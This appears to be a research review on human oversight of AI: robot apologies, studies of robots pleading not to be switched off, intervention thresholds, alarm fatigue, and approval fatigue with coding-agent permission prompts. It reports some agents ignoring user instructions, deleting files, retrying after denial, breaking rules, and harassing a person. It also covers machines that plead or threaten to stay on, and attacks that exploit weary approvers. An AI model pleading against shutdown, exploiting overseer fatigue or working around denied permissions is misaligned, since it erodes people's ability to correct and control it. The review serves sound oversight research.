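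Apologies by machines have mixed effects. Harland and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which an apology restored a robot's likeability but did much less for its perceived intelligence. That would be reasonable, since an apology doesn't show that the robot can now do its task. In simulated evacuations, Robinette and his colleagues found that apologies and promises could persuade people to follow a robot again if the robot made them when it next asked for trust, but not if it made them immediately after the mistake.

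The best response may also depend on whether people think the offender couldn't do the job properly (a failure of competence) or knowingly broke a rule or deceived someone (a failure of integrity). Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks (2004) tested this by asking people to judge a job applicant accused of a past violation. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but less when it concerned integrity.

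A likely reason is that people make allowances for mistakes, because even a capable accountant can get a tax return wrong. One deliberate lie seems to reveal more about a person's character, so admitting to it can do more harm than apologizing does good. But Kim and colleagues also found that an apology worked better than a denial when evidence of guilt emerged later, so a guilty party can gain from a denial only until such evidence emerges. When the evidence pointed to innocence, a denial worked better.

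These participants were judging a human, and it is harder to tell which kind of failure a machine has committed. Research on perceived intentions suggests that one user may see a deleted folder as a glitch and another as defiance. If the agent writes "I broke your rule" to the first user, she might start to see a failure of competence as a breach of integrity, even if the real cause was a lost instruction. A false denial is worse, because it misleads the person who has to decide whether to stop the system. She can use activity logs to detect it, but only if she has access to them and knows what to look for.

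People may trust a system again once they know why it fails. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had people use an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. After seeing the aid make errors, participants distrusted even reliable versions of it, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, sometimes when they weren't warranted. An explanation is useful if it helps people predict when the system will fail again, but it can also make a failure feel resolved when the system hasn't changed.

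### Whether a language model's apology predicts its behaviour

A person who apologises may remember the embarrassment and be more careful next time, but a language model usually can't learn from a single conversation in this way, because its parameters, the numbers that determine its responses, don't normally change while someone is using it. Its promise can influence later replies only if it remains in the text that the model is processing, or if the software saves it to a file that the model will read again. Even a saved promise could be lost, because it is only another instruction, and Summer Yue's agent had already lost one.

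Harland and colleagues note that an AI system needs several abilities to apologise fully, including recognising when an apology is due, working out what happened and correcting its behaviour. A language model can write a fluent apology without being able to do the last two. MJ Rathbun, for example, apologised to Scott Shambaugh but left its attack on him online.

An apology from an AI system is weaker evidence that a fault has been fixed if the system would probably have apologised anyway. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody has fixed the fault that made her agent ignore instructions. If the agent is equally likely to apologise with or without the fix, its apology should leave her estimate at 30%.

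She would learn more by giving the agent the same job five times, using copies of her files. Suppose a repaired agent would always pass, and an unrepaired one would pass each attempt independently half the time. The unrepaired agent would have about a 3% chance of passing all five, so five clean runs would raise her estimate that the agent is repaired from 30% to about 93%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation only works if the test reproduces the conditions that caused the failure, which Yue's small test inbox did not.

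Some statements from an agent are more informative than an apology after a complaint. If the agent reports an error before anyone has noticed, the user at least learns about the damage sooner. If it identifies a cause, its account may be wrong, but the user or operator can test it by checking the logs, reproducing the fault and seeing whether a repair removes it. Meanwhile, the operator can revoke the agent's permission to delete files, which will protect the user whether or not the agent meant what it wrote.

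## Do people hesitate to switch off a machine that protests or seems to suffer?

Many people hesitate, and a plea stops some of them from switching the machine off. In two experiments, about a third of the people whose robot asked to stay on left it on. In an earlier experiment, everybody switched the robot off, but people whose robot had been clever and polite took more than half a minute on average to do it. These studies show that a plea can delay a shutdown, but they were small and none of the robots was dangerous, so they don't show how often a plea would delay a necessary shutdown.

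### Begging to stay on

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people team up with a small cat-like robot called iCat to play Mastermind, a game of working out a hidden colour code. The robot made clever suggestions to some participants and poor ones to others. It was also either agreeable, asking politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

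Participants read in their instructions that they would have to switch the robot off after the game, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. The experimenter left the room and, after eight minutes of play, gave the order by walkie-talkie. All versions of the robot immediately began to beg, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" Participants switched the robot off by turning a dial, which gradually slowed its speech. If they turned the dial back, the speech sped up again.

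All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. The table shows how many seconds they took on average.

| Robot's suggestions | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 11.8 | 17.7 |
| Clever | 15.3 | 34.5 |

Each average comes from only 8 or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues ask readers to treat the results with great care. The effect of intelligence only just reached statistical significance. Timing also began at the order to switch the robot off, so the results include the time people spent listening to it beg.

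Bartneck and colleagues used hesitation to measure how alive the robot seemed, and concluded that clever, agreeable robots seem more alive. But they had no other measure of this, and people may have hesitated for other reasons, such as feeling that they owed a favour to a robot that had helped them. Bartneck and colleagues discuss this possibility, but argue that people would return the favour only if they thought the robot was to some degree alive.

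Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reports that an observing scientist forced everyone to turn the robot off. But according to the paper, participants were alone with the robot, and nobody pressed them to carry out the order after it was given. The article also quotes Bartneck as saying that people hesitate particularly when the robot would lose its memory or personality. He may be right, but his experiment couldn't test this because every participant read the same warning.

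### Hearing a robot object

Since iCat begged in every version, the experiment can't show what difference the begging made. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, compared a robot that objected to being switched off with one that didn't. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta.

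Nao was sociable with some participants. It joked that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and said it was looking forward to its birthday. It was machinelike with the others, and only recorded each answer and moved on. The experimenter secretly controlled the robot from another room.

At the end, a voice over the loudspeaker said, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." For about half the participants, Nao then cried, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again". For the rest, it stayed silent.

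Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Whether the robot had been sociable or machinelike did not significantly affect this choice, but it did affect how long people hesitated before switching the robot off. The table shows the average hesitation in seconds.

| Robot's manner | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
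| Sociable | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Machinelike | 14.4 | 4.3 |

Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest over the sociable robot. They suggest that the machinelike robot's outburst contradicted its earlier behavior, so people needed time to make sense of it. The sociable robot had already talked about its likes and dislikes, which would have made its fear less surprising.

This is plausible, but nobody measured how confused people were. Switch-off times for the machinelike robot that objected also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, so a few very long waits may have raised the average. The averages also exclude everyone who left the robot on, and these people may have been the most hesitant.

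The timing was better than in the earlier study because the clock started only after the robot had finished its objection. Stopping the clock at the first attempt to press the button also helped, since about half of those who tried to switch the robot off needed more than one attempt.

### When someone has already ordered the shutdown

Horstmann's participants were not disobeying anyone when they left the robot on. An overseer may have clear instructions to stop a system, so it matters whether a plea can lead someone to disobey an order. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 students in Hungary in advance that they must switch Nao off at the end of a task. When a participant was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

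Thirty-five of them (33%) did not switch it off. This figure includes people who only told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they didn't know what to do, so some of the 35 were asking for advice rather than refusing. The experimenter then assured them that switching the robot off was safe and would not harm it. Asking first is sensible when a robot is standing harmlessly on a table, but if a machine were doing damage, the delay could allow it to do more.

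Őrsi and colleagues also varied people's relationship with the robot. One group supervised the robot, approving or forbidding each move it made across a board of picture tiles. A second group and the robot guided each other as equals, while a third only described a route to it. Ten of the 35 supervisors did not switch the robot off, compared with 13 of 38 people in the second group and 12 of 33 in the third. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

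Being in charge did seem to affect how quickly people decided. Supervisors were quicker than the others to reject the robot's request and slower to grant it. They held the role only for a short game, so people who oversee systems for a living might react differently.

People who reported more tension after the robot's plea were more likely to leave it on. Őrsi and colleagues suggest that they may have been too shocked to act, or may have done what a frightened creature asked of them. However, participants filled in the questionnaire after choosing, and two of its four tension questions asked how unsure they had been about switching the robot off and how hard the decision was. Someone who had just failed to press the button would naturally score highly on both, so the result partly measures the same hesitation twice.

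The three experiments gave quite different results:

| Experiment | Instruction | Robot pleaded? | Did not switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | They would have to | Yes | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | They could if they liked | Yes | 13 of 43 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | They could if they liked | No | 1 of 42 |
| Őrsi and colleagues | They must after the task | Yes | 35 of 106* |

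*\*Includes people who only asked the experimenter what to do.*

The firmness of the instruction can't explain this pattern by itself, since nobody disobeyed in the first experiment and up to a third did in the last. Timing may be one reason. Bartneck's participants received the order seconds before the plea, while the Hungarian students received theirs before the game. The students could also ask someone nearby instead of obeying or refusing. Nao, which is shaped like a person and said it was afraid, may also have moved people more than a robot cat could. The experiments differed in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

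Beliefs about minds may also matter. According to Őrsi and colleagues, a 2019 study by Spatola found that people who believe the mind is separate from the body were more likely to switch off a protesting robot. Someone with that belief has a reason to doubt that the robot could feel fear.

### When someone insists, or pays

Even strong discomfort may not stop people if an authority tells them to continue. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment that repeated Stanley Milgram's study of obedience with a robot in place of the human victim. An experimenter told participants to give the robot increasingly severe electric shocks, and urged them on if they wanted to stop. The participants felt sorry for the robot and were uncomfortable throughout, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in the corresponding version with a human victim, played by an actor.

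Horstmann and colleagues review another study, in which every participant obeyed an instruction to smash a small robot with a hammer. Most giggled or laughed while hitting it, which the reviewers think may have been a way to release tension. An overseer who laughs while shutting a system down may therefore still be uneasy about it.

These results suggest that a firm instruction from a manager could help an overseer stop a machine that needs stopping, even if she pities it. The instruction could equally lead her to ignore a moral doubt she should have taken seriously, since people in the Milgram version obeyed without any good reason to hurt the robot.

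Other researchers replaced the insistent authority with an offer of money. In *Reluctance to Harm AI*, 394 people recruited online played three rounds of a game with ChatGPT. In each round they could "harm" it for a small payment or leave it alone. ChatGPT described its pain at length and pleaded with them to stop if they harmed it, and wrote that it was grateful and relieved if they didn't.

People can apparently pass up money to avoid harming an AI even when they doubt that it can suffer. Most participants remained sceptical, but on average they harmed the AI in only 1.8 of the 3 rounds. A later version of the preprint, *Moral Concern for AI*, describes the game with 498 Americans and a newer model, GPT-4o. These participants were also generally sceptical, and harmed the AI in an average of 1.4 rounds.

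An average of 1.8 could mean that nearly everyone harmed the chatbot about twice, or that 60% of people harmed it every time and 40% never did. Pity might therefore restrain almost everyone a little or a minority completely. We also can't tell from the averages how much of the restraint came from the pleading. With so little money at stake, some people may have spared the chatbot because they wanted to see what it would write when grateful.

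The participants' scepticism still suggests that teaching overseers that a system has no feelings might not remove their reluctance. Kevin Roose's unease about Sydney suggests the same.

### How a shutdown looks

People can feel bad about switching off a machine even if it doesn't talk. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm leaned in and nodded as if interested. The researcher then asked them to turn the arm off to prevent it from overheating. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once, which is how robots usually shut down, and the arm collapsed. For the other half, the arm first folded slowly inward, a movement designed to look like falling asleep.

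Of the 20 people who saw the arm collapse, 17 described the movement in negative terms, such as "dead" or "dying". One called it tragic and "kind of sad". Of the 20 who saw the arm fold up, only 3 described the movement negatively, and most of the rest saw the arm as going to sleep or returning to its place.

Some of this language may mean less than it seems to, since people also say that a phone has died without mourning it. But Oberlender and Erel also found that 11 of the 14 people in the collapse group who talked about how the shutdown had affected them described a negative response. One of the 11 thought the robot had looked helpless.

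The folding arm also seemed more alive, scoring 3.1 out of 5 on a questionnaire, against 2.7 for the collapsing one. Yet it wasn't more upsetting to turn off, which suggests that seeming alive isn't the only thing that makes people reluctant to switch a machine off. They may care more about what they think switching off does to the machine, and so feel better about turning off a lively machine that seems to fall asleep than a less lively one that seems to die.

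Everyone pressed the switch before they saw the arm react, so the study can't show whether the movement made them hesitate. Someone who has watched a robot collapse might be slower to stop it next time, but nobody tested that.

People can also feel sorry for a machine they have never met. Oberlender and Erel cite an analysis of posts about hitchBOT, a talking robot that hitchhiked across several countries until vandals destroyed it. People thought the destruction was morally wrong, and some wrote that hitchBOT had been "murdered". An operator who withdraws a well-liked system may face a similar reaction from many people, as Microsoft did on a smaller scale when it restricted Sydney.

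### Pity, respect, surprise and the experimenter's wishes

The most direct evidence about why people spare a machine comes from the 14 people who left Nao on in Horstmann's experiment, including the one whose robot had said nothing. They explained their decision in writing, and could give more than one reason:

- Eight felt sorry for the robot because it was afraid of the dark.
- Six did not want to act against its will.
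- Three said that they had a free choice.
- Two wondered whether it would carry on interacting with them.
- Two were afraid of doing something wrong.
- One was surprised by the objection.

Pity was therefore the most common reason, followed by respect for what the robot had said it wanted. Horstmann and colleagues give more weight to the second, arguing that people hesitated because the objection made the robot seem autonomous. As evidence, they point out that people who liked the robot more did not take longer to switch it off, although they felt slightly more stressed afterwards.

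But hesitating is different from refusing, and the people who refused to switch Nao off wrote more about its fear than its will. People can also pity a creature without liking it. The experiment can't show whether people responded to the robot's wish or its fear, because Nao expressed both together. A robot that calmly said it would prefer to stay on would help test whether people respect a wish when there is little to pity, and one that whimpered without asking for anything would help test whether pity alone affects them.

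In terms of mind perception, the first robot's appeal depends mainly on people seeing agency in it (the ability to plan and act), and the second's on their seeing experience (the ability to feel). It would be useful to know which appeal overseers find harder to ignore.

Surprise is a better explanation for the delays than for the refusals. It would explain why people waited so long with the machinelike robot, and 51 of the 106 students in the Hungarian study mentioned being surprised in their interviews. Horstmann and colleagues also found that people keen on technology took longer when the robot objected, perhaps because they were curious about what it would do next. Yet only one of the 14 people who left Nao on gave surprise as a reason. An overseer who knows that a system sometimes begs might therefore act faster, but knowing this may not help her much if she feels sorry for it.

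People may also have been trying to work out what the experimenter wanted. When Nao stayed silent, 41 of 42 people switched it off, though the voice on the loudspeaker had only said that they could. Participants rated that statement at 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice). Many were therefore unsure whether they had a choice. When the robot cried out, some participants, who knew that cameras were recording them, may have guessed that its plea was the real point of the study and that a considerate person would spare it.

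The chatbot game provides some evidence that a wish to look kind is not the full explanation, since its participants were online and the researchers paid them to cause harm. But they also knew that someone would study their choices, and none of these experiments rules out such a wish. It could also affect an overseer whose colleagues read the logs.

In all three switch-off experiments, leaving the robot on also harmed nobody and cost the participant no money. Someone who thought there was a tiny chance that the robot was frightened lost nothing by sparing it, so it is hard to call that decision a mistake. In the chatbot game, kindness did cost money, but only a little, and only the participant paid. If sparing a machine meant that it would delete a colleague's files, pity for the colleague would push people towards switching it off.

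### Machines that threaten as well as plead

The robots in the switch-off experiments were pleasant or neutral, apart from the disagreeable iCat, and none had done any harm. People might have much less sympathy for a system that had just insulted or blackmailed them. None of these experiments varied hostility and pleading together, so they don't show whether a plea would still make people hesitate after a threat.

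The disagreeable iCat robot is the closest example to a hostile machine. When it begged, people took an average of 12 to 15 seconds to switch it off, compared with 18 to 35 seconds for the agreeable version. But insisting on a turn in a board game is much milder than threatening to ruin someone, and these averages come from very few people.

People who generally dislike robots may also be less affected by a plea. In Horstmann's experiment, people with strongly negative attitudes to robots took about the same time to switch Nao off whether or not it objected. In the Hungarian study, the final statistical model linked negative attitudes to a higher chance of switching the robot off, but a simple comparison found no reliable difference in attitudes between those who did and those who didn't. Both studies measured general attitudes to robots before people met the robot, so they don't show how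 people react to a particular robot that has given them a reason to dislike it.

People who are angered by a machine's threat may find it easy to switch the machine off, but those who are frightened might comply, especially if they think it could carry out the threat. In that case fear, as well as pity, would lead people to leave the machine running.

The goodbye experiment tested begging and coercion by the companion chatbot Jessie on separate groups of users. Among the users whose replies De Freitas and colleagues coded, 54% answered the begging politely and 21% reacted negatively. Users showed less goodwill when Jessie pretended to grab their arm, but more of them were still polite than hostile.

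These users were ending a chat, not switching Jessie off, and they could be polite without giving in. After Jessie had begged them more than once, one user reassured it, "You have been more than enough", and told it to take care of itself, but still made clear that they were leaving.

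## Do frightened or weary overseers intervene at the right moment?

Frightened or weary overseers often fail to intervene at the right moment. Fear may lead them to act quickly on a misreading of the situation, and weariness may keep them from acting at all. The evidence on weariness is stronger. In a test with more than a thousand people, those who had to approve an AI agent's commands stopped about one in seven of the dangerous ones, and fewer late in a session. But stopping a system that is working properly isn't necessarily a mistake, so it helps to work out first when the benefits of stopping outweigh the drawbacks.

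### When stopping is worth the cost

Suppose an AI agent runs a company's payroll every night and an overseer can stop it. Stopping it when nothing is wrong costs C_F, in overtime and late wages (F stands for false alarm). Letting a real failure run costs C_M (M stands for miss). If the probability of a failure is p, stopping costs (1 − p) × C_F on average, because the stop is wasted only when nothing is wrong. Letting the agent run costs p × C_M on average. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

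p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold. If a justified stop also does some harm, C_M is the harm from missing the failure minus the harm from stopping it. Under this formula, one huge loss is no worse than many small ones that add up to the same amount, so a company that a single failure could bankrupt should stop the system sooner than the threshold implies.

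Suppose a needless stop costs £20,000 and a missed failure costs £980,000. The threshold is then 20,000 / 1,000,000, or 2%. Suppose also that the agent fails in 1% of its runs, and that monitoring software gives a warning in 90% of the runs that fail and 10% of those that don't. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 runs.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent fails | 90 | 10 | 100 |
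| Agent works | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 warnings are real, so a warning means an 8.3% chance of failure. This is more than four times the threshold, so the overseer should stop the agent at every warning, although 11 of every 12 stops will be needless. Over all 1,080 warnings, stopping costs £19.8 million and letting the agent run costs £88.2 million. When there is no warning, the chance of failure is about 0.1%, so she should leave the agent alone.

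The right response to a warning depends on how often the agent fails and how much a miss costs. If the agent failed in only one run in a thousand, a warning would mean a 0.9% chance of failure, and she should let it run. If a miss cost a hundred times as much, the threshold for stopping the agent would drop to 0.02%. That is lower than the risk on a night without a warning, so the company should not run the agent at all with this monitor.

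### What feelings do to the threshold

An overseer also weighs consequences that don't appear in the company's accounts. Suppose explaining a needless stop to her manager would feel as bad to her as losing another £80,000. Her threshold for stopping the agent is now 100,000 / 1,080,000, or 9.3%. A warning still means an 8.3% chance of failure, so she lets the agent run every time. The same would happen if the embarrassment felt as bad as losing any amount above about £69,000.

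Pity works slightly differently, because she may feel it even when the stop turns out to be right. If every stop feels £80,000 worse, her threshold rises to 10%. Whether some concern for the system counts as a real cost is an ethical question. If it doesn't, her pity costs the company far more than her needless stops would have.

Fear should push her the other way, since frightened people tend to judge risks as higher. But on a quiet night she would have to overestimate the chance of failure by a factor of about 18 before she stopped the agent. In this example, moderate fear does little harm, while enough pity or embarrassment makes the warning useless. Fear matters more when the chance of failure is just below the threshold. If a warning means a 0.9% chance of failure, an overseer who more than doubles that figure will stop an agent she should have left running.

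Anger could also lower the threshold for intervening. An overseer who would enjoy switching the agent off may see no downside to a needless stop, in which case she would stop it over any risk at all.

### After many false alarms

An overseer who follows the formula will stop the payroll agent in about one run in nine, and most of those stops will be unnecessary. After a few months, she may start ignoring the warnings. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz studied how warnings lose credibility, which he called the false alarm effect. His experiments examined the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and time pressure. He also tried to restore people's trust in the warnings by explaining what had caused the false ones.

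False alarms can do damage even when people keep responding to them. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a drifting target with a joystick while also watching a gauge and working out in their heads whether it had left its safe range. Some students had an automated aid that spoke aloud when it detected a failure.

Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them. One version of the aid was perfect. An oversensitive version caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and an undersensitive version gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect. The table shows how often the students reported a failure.

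| Aid | After a true alarm | After a false alarm | When the aid missed a failure | When the aid was rightly silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | – | – | 7% |
| Oversensitive | 93% | 35% | – | 8% |
| Undersensitive | 100% | – | 95% | 18% |

The oversensitive aid caught every failure, and students who used it acted on 93% of its true alarms. But they had trouble telling true alarms from false ones, and they were worse at distinguishing failures from normal running than students with the undersensitive aid or no aid.

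Students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure also did worse at the joystick task than students with the perfect aid, even in the seconds before any alarm. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students were checking the gauge while the aid was silent. They had no need to, but the false alarms seem to have made them doubt the aid even when it was silent. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* and found a similar pattern, with frequent false alarms drawing attention to the gauges and away from other tasks.

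The payroll overseer might behave differently from the students. Responding to the oversensitive aid's alarms made sense because 40 of the 72 were true. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right. Someone whose warnings are false 11 times in 12 has more reason to stop responding to them. If she can't tell whether a stopped run would have failed, she also won't learn which of her stops were justified.

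### Startle, surprise and threat

Even an overseer who takes a warning seriously may respond badly if it catches her off guard. Aviation researchers distinguish *startle*, the jolt from a sudden, intense event, from *surprise*, which people feel when events don't fit their understanding of a situation. Landman and colleagues (2017) argue that a surprised pilot has to find a new explanation for what the aircraft is doing, and that stress makes this harder. In their simulator tests, airline pilots followed the stall recovery procedure less well when the stall was unexpected.

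An agent that deletes files makes no noise, so it is more likely to surprise its overseer than to startle her. Summer Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks, so surprise could help explain why she sent it several messages that failed to stop it.

Expecting harm also changes what people perceive. In *The impact of prior and ongoing threat*, Papini and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments, each asking 90 people to tell a target face from similar ones. When the researchers paired the target with a threat, people responded faster but less accurately, and more readily mistook harmless faces for the threatening one. The effect was clearest while the threat continued.

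Lojowska and colleagues (2015) had people judge the orientation of striped patterns, sometimes under threat of an electric shock. The threat made people better at judging coarse stripes and worse at judging fine ones. People whose hearts slowed more, a sign of freezing, were better at judging the coarse stripes.

If something similar happens with text, a frightened overseer might see at once that an agent is deleting files but misread which folder they are in. This is only a guess, because a terminal window has little in common with faces or stripes. Mistaking a few harmless events for threats may also be acceptable when a miss is 49 times as bad as a needless stop. The loss of accuracy is more worrying, since someone who misreads the screen may stop the wrong process and leave the harmful one running.

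### What carries over from alarms and cockpits

Dixon and Wickens studied alarms, mostly in simulated flight, and Landman and colleagues studied pilots. The machines in both sets of studies failed in ways defined beforehand. A stall, for example, has a known recovery procedure, and a gauge has a safe range. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions or every failure of an agent built to work flexibly. The overseer of such an agent may have no procedure to follow.

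Overseers of AI agents also have a harder time checking than Dixon's students, who could settle any doubt by reading one gauge. An agent can produce plans, commands and messages faster than anyone can review them, and its own account of what it did may be misleading. Overseers may also face attackers who exploit their fatigue, which students in a laboratory do not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear out human approvers, or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

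An agent may keep trying after a user denies it permission. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents then look for another way to do the task. This is useful if the user objected only to one step, such as opening a sensitive file. If she objected to the agent's goal, she has to notice the second attempt too.

The biggest difference may be that many agents have no alarm and instead ask for permission, often before routine actions. The payroll warning was usually false, but when it appeared, the chance of failure was 8.3% instead of 1%. A permission prompt that appears before nearly every command barely changes that chance, so the overseer has to read the command to find any danger. The cockpit research is a reasonable guide to how false alarms and surprise affect people, but it gives no usable estimate of how often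 the overseer of an AI agent will miss something.

### Approving without reading

The best numbers on permission prompts come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. Anthropic gains if human review looks bad, because it is arguing for replacing most manual approval in its coding agent with an automatic check. The high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless, because most commands are probably safe and a careful reader would approve those too.

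In a more informative experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

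Testers who knew someone was evaluating them might have been more careful than usual. But they were working in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of their own, which could have made them less careful. The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, though the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even if developers caught dangerous commands three times as often in their own projects, they would still approve more than half of them.

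Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. In 31, the prompt hadn't told the user enough to make an informed choice. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains, so even a careful reader can miss the danger. The reports can't show how often approval goes wrong, since people have little reason to report an agent that left their files alone.

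A record of approvals is also a poor measure of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people who approve repeatedly may be tired, acting from habit or under pressure to deliver. An operator who mistakes their approvals for trust might then give the agent more freedom.

Checking an agent's result afterwards doesn't fully replace checking its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that the effects of those actions may never appear in the code the agent hands over. For example, an agent could send a password to a stranger while writing a perfect function.

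However, experienced users still pay some attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic data in which new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among the most experienced. The rate at which they interrupted it also rose, from about 5% to 9%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* interprets this pattern as users learning to watch the work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong. That may be right, but experienced users may also have set harder tasks, which would give them more reasons to interrupt. An interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment, but it doesn't show how many problems they missed.

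### When the system usually works

When a system works well for a long time, its overseers also get little practice at intervening. Mitchell and colleagues trace this idea to Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an *irony of automation*: the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. The operator loses both skill and *situation awareness*, an up-to-date understanding of what is going on. When an agent needs help after working for three hours, its overseer must first work out what it has been doing.

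Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train new models on the reactions of people who were no longer judging carefully. Their position paper draws on research of varying strength. Decades of work support the finding that people lose track of a process they only watch. The evidence that AI tools cause lasting damage to people's thinking is newer and more limited, and some of it comes from studies of essay writing, which is very different from supervising an agent.

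For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers experienced in using coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers limited what an agent could do before it started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They found unfamiliar code hard to review, so some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

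Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as "efficient, not perfect" oversight. The threshold formula partly supports it, since an hour spent checking a harmless change is an hour lost. But the shortcut works only if the tests cover whatever could go wrong. It fails for silent defects that pass every test, which participants in the earlier Python experiment also tended to miss. Dhanorkar and colleagues studied keen, well-resourced users at technology companies, and they expect other people to find the job harder.

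Intervening in time also depends on recognising when to act. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents that operated live websites for them. The researchers compared four strategies that differed in how much people delegated and how closely they stayed involved. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they didn't improve people's success in correcting such actions to the same degree once the actions were visible.

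Keeping the controls within reach wasn't enough, because people also had to recognise when a particular moment called for judgement. Chen and colleagues conclude that more human involvement doesn't by itself make oversight effective. Anthropic's data on Claude Code point in a similar direction, since users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. This suggests that the same people who click through permission prompts can still say no when they have a whole plan to consider. It doesn't prove that they spot more danger in plans, because a plan may just give them more to disagree about.

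This research does not show that agents would do better alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of several systems in which people and agents together outperformed fully autonomous agents. A tired overseer who misses most problems may still catch a serious one, but it is dangerous for an operator to count on her to catch nearly all of them.

### How overseers feel about the job

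In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, twelve people with experience of marking exams had 20 minutes to check an AI model's marks for 82 short answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer.

Most of the overseers began by marking everything again themselves instead of just overseeing the AI. They soon found that they couldn't finish and that the AI was saving them no work. They described feeling frustrated, stressed, confused and uncertain, and some felt useless, bored or tired. Some felt so responsible for errors that they were willing to finish the marking at weekends. The AI was neither hostile nor broken, so stress and boredom can affect oversight before a system has done anything alarming.

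Two participants in the same workshop felt very differently about correcting the AI's grading. One looked for answers the AI had given full marks, because this seemed most efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students who would otherwise have kept them. The other looked for students the AI might have failed unfairly, and had a more positive experience. This participant thought that giving a student too many points did no harm.

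Lowering a mark felt bad in a way that raising one did not. If other markers feel the same way, they will correct the AI more readily when it is too harsh than when it is too generous, even if they notice both errors. The overseer of the payroll agent faces a similar imbalance when she knows whose wages will be delayed if she stops the agent but can't yet picture anyone a failure would hurt.

Another participant felt less lonely and more secure in their decisions because they could share responsibility with the AI. This may reassure an overseer, but it could also make a miss feel less serious. If a miss felt half as bad to the overseer in the payroll example, her threshold for stopping the agent would nearly double, from 2% to 3.9%. She would still stop it after a warning, but less embarrassment or pity would be enough to make her let it run.

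Twelve people reviewing exam answers can't show how common any of these feelings are. They were also new to the task, and no real marks depended on their work. Someone who has overseen an agent for a year may have stopped feeling frustrated, either because she has learned which cases need her attention or because she no longer looks closely.

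## How do companies decide whether to keep a troubling system running?

Companies rarely withdraw a troubling AI system for good. More often they limit or pause it, sometimes long after the first sign of trouble, then add safeguards and restart it. In the best-documented case, staff at OpenAI saw AI agents breaking rules about eight weeks before the company contained them. Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from the companies themselves, and it is fairly good evidence of what they did but weaker evidence of why.

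### Why failing projects continue

An overseer who stops a payroll agent for a night mostly has to weigh the effects of losing it for that night. A company deciding whether to keep a system running has also paid for it and promised it to customers, and someone there approved it. *Escalation of commitment* means continuing a failing course of action because of what people have already put into it.

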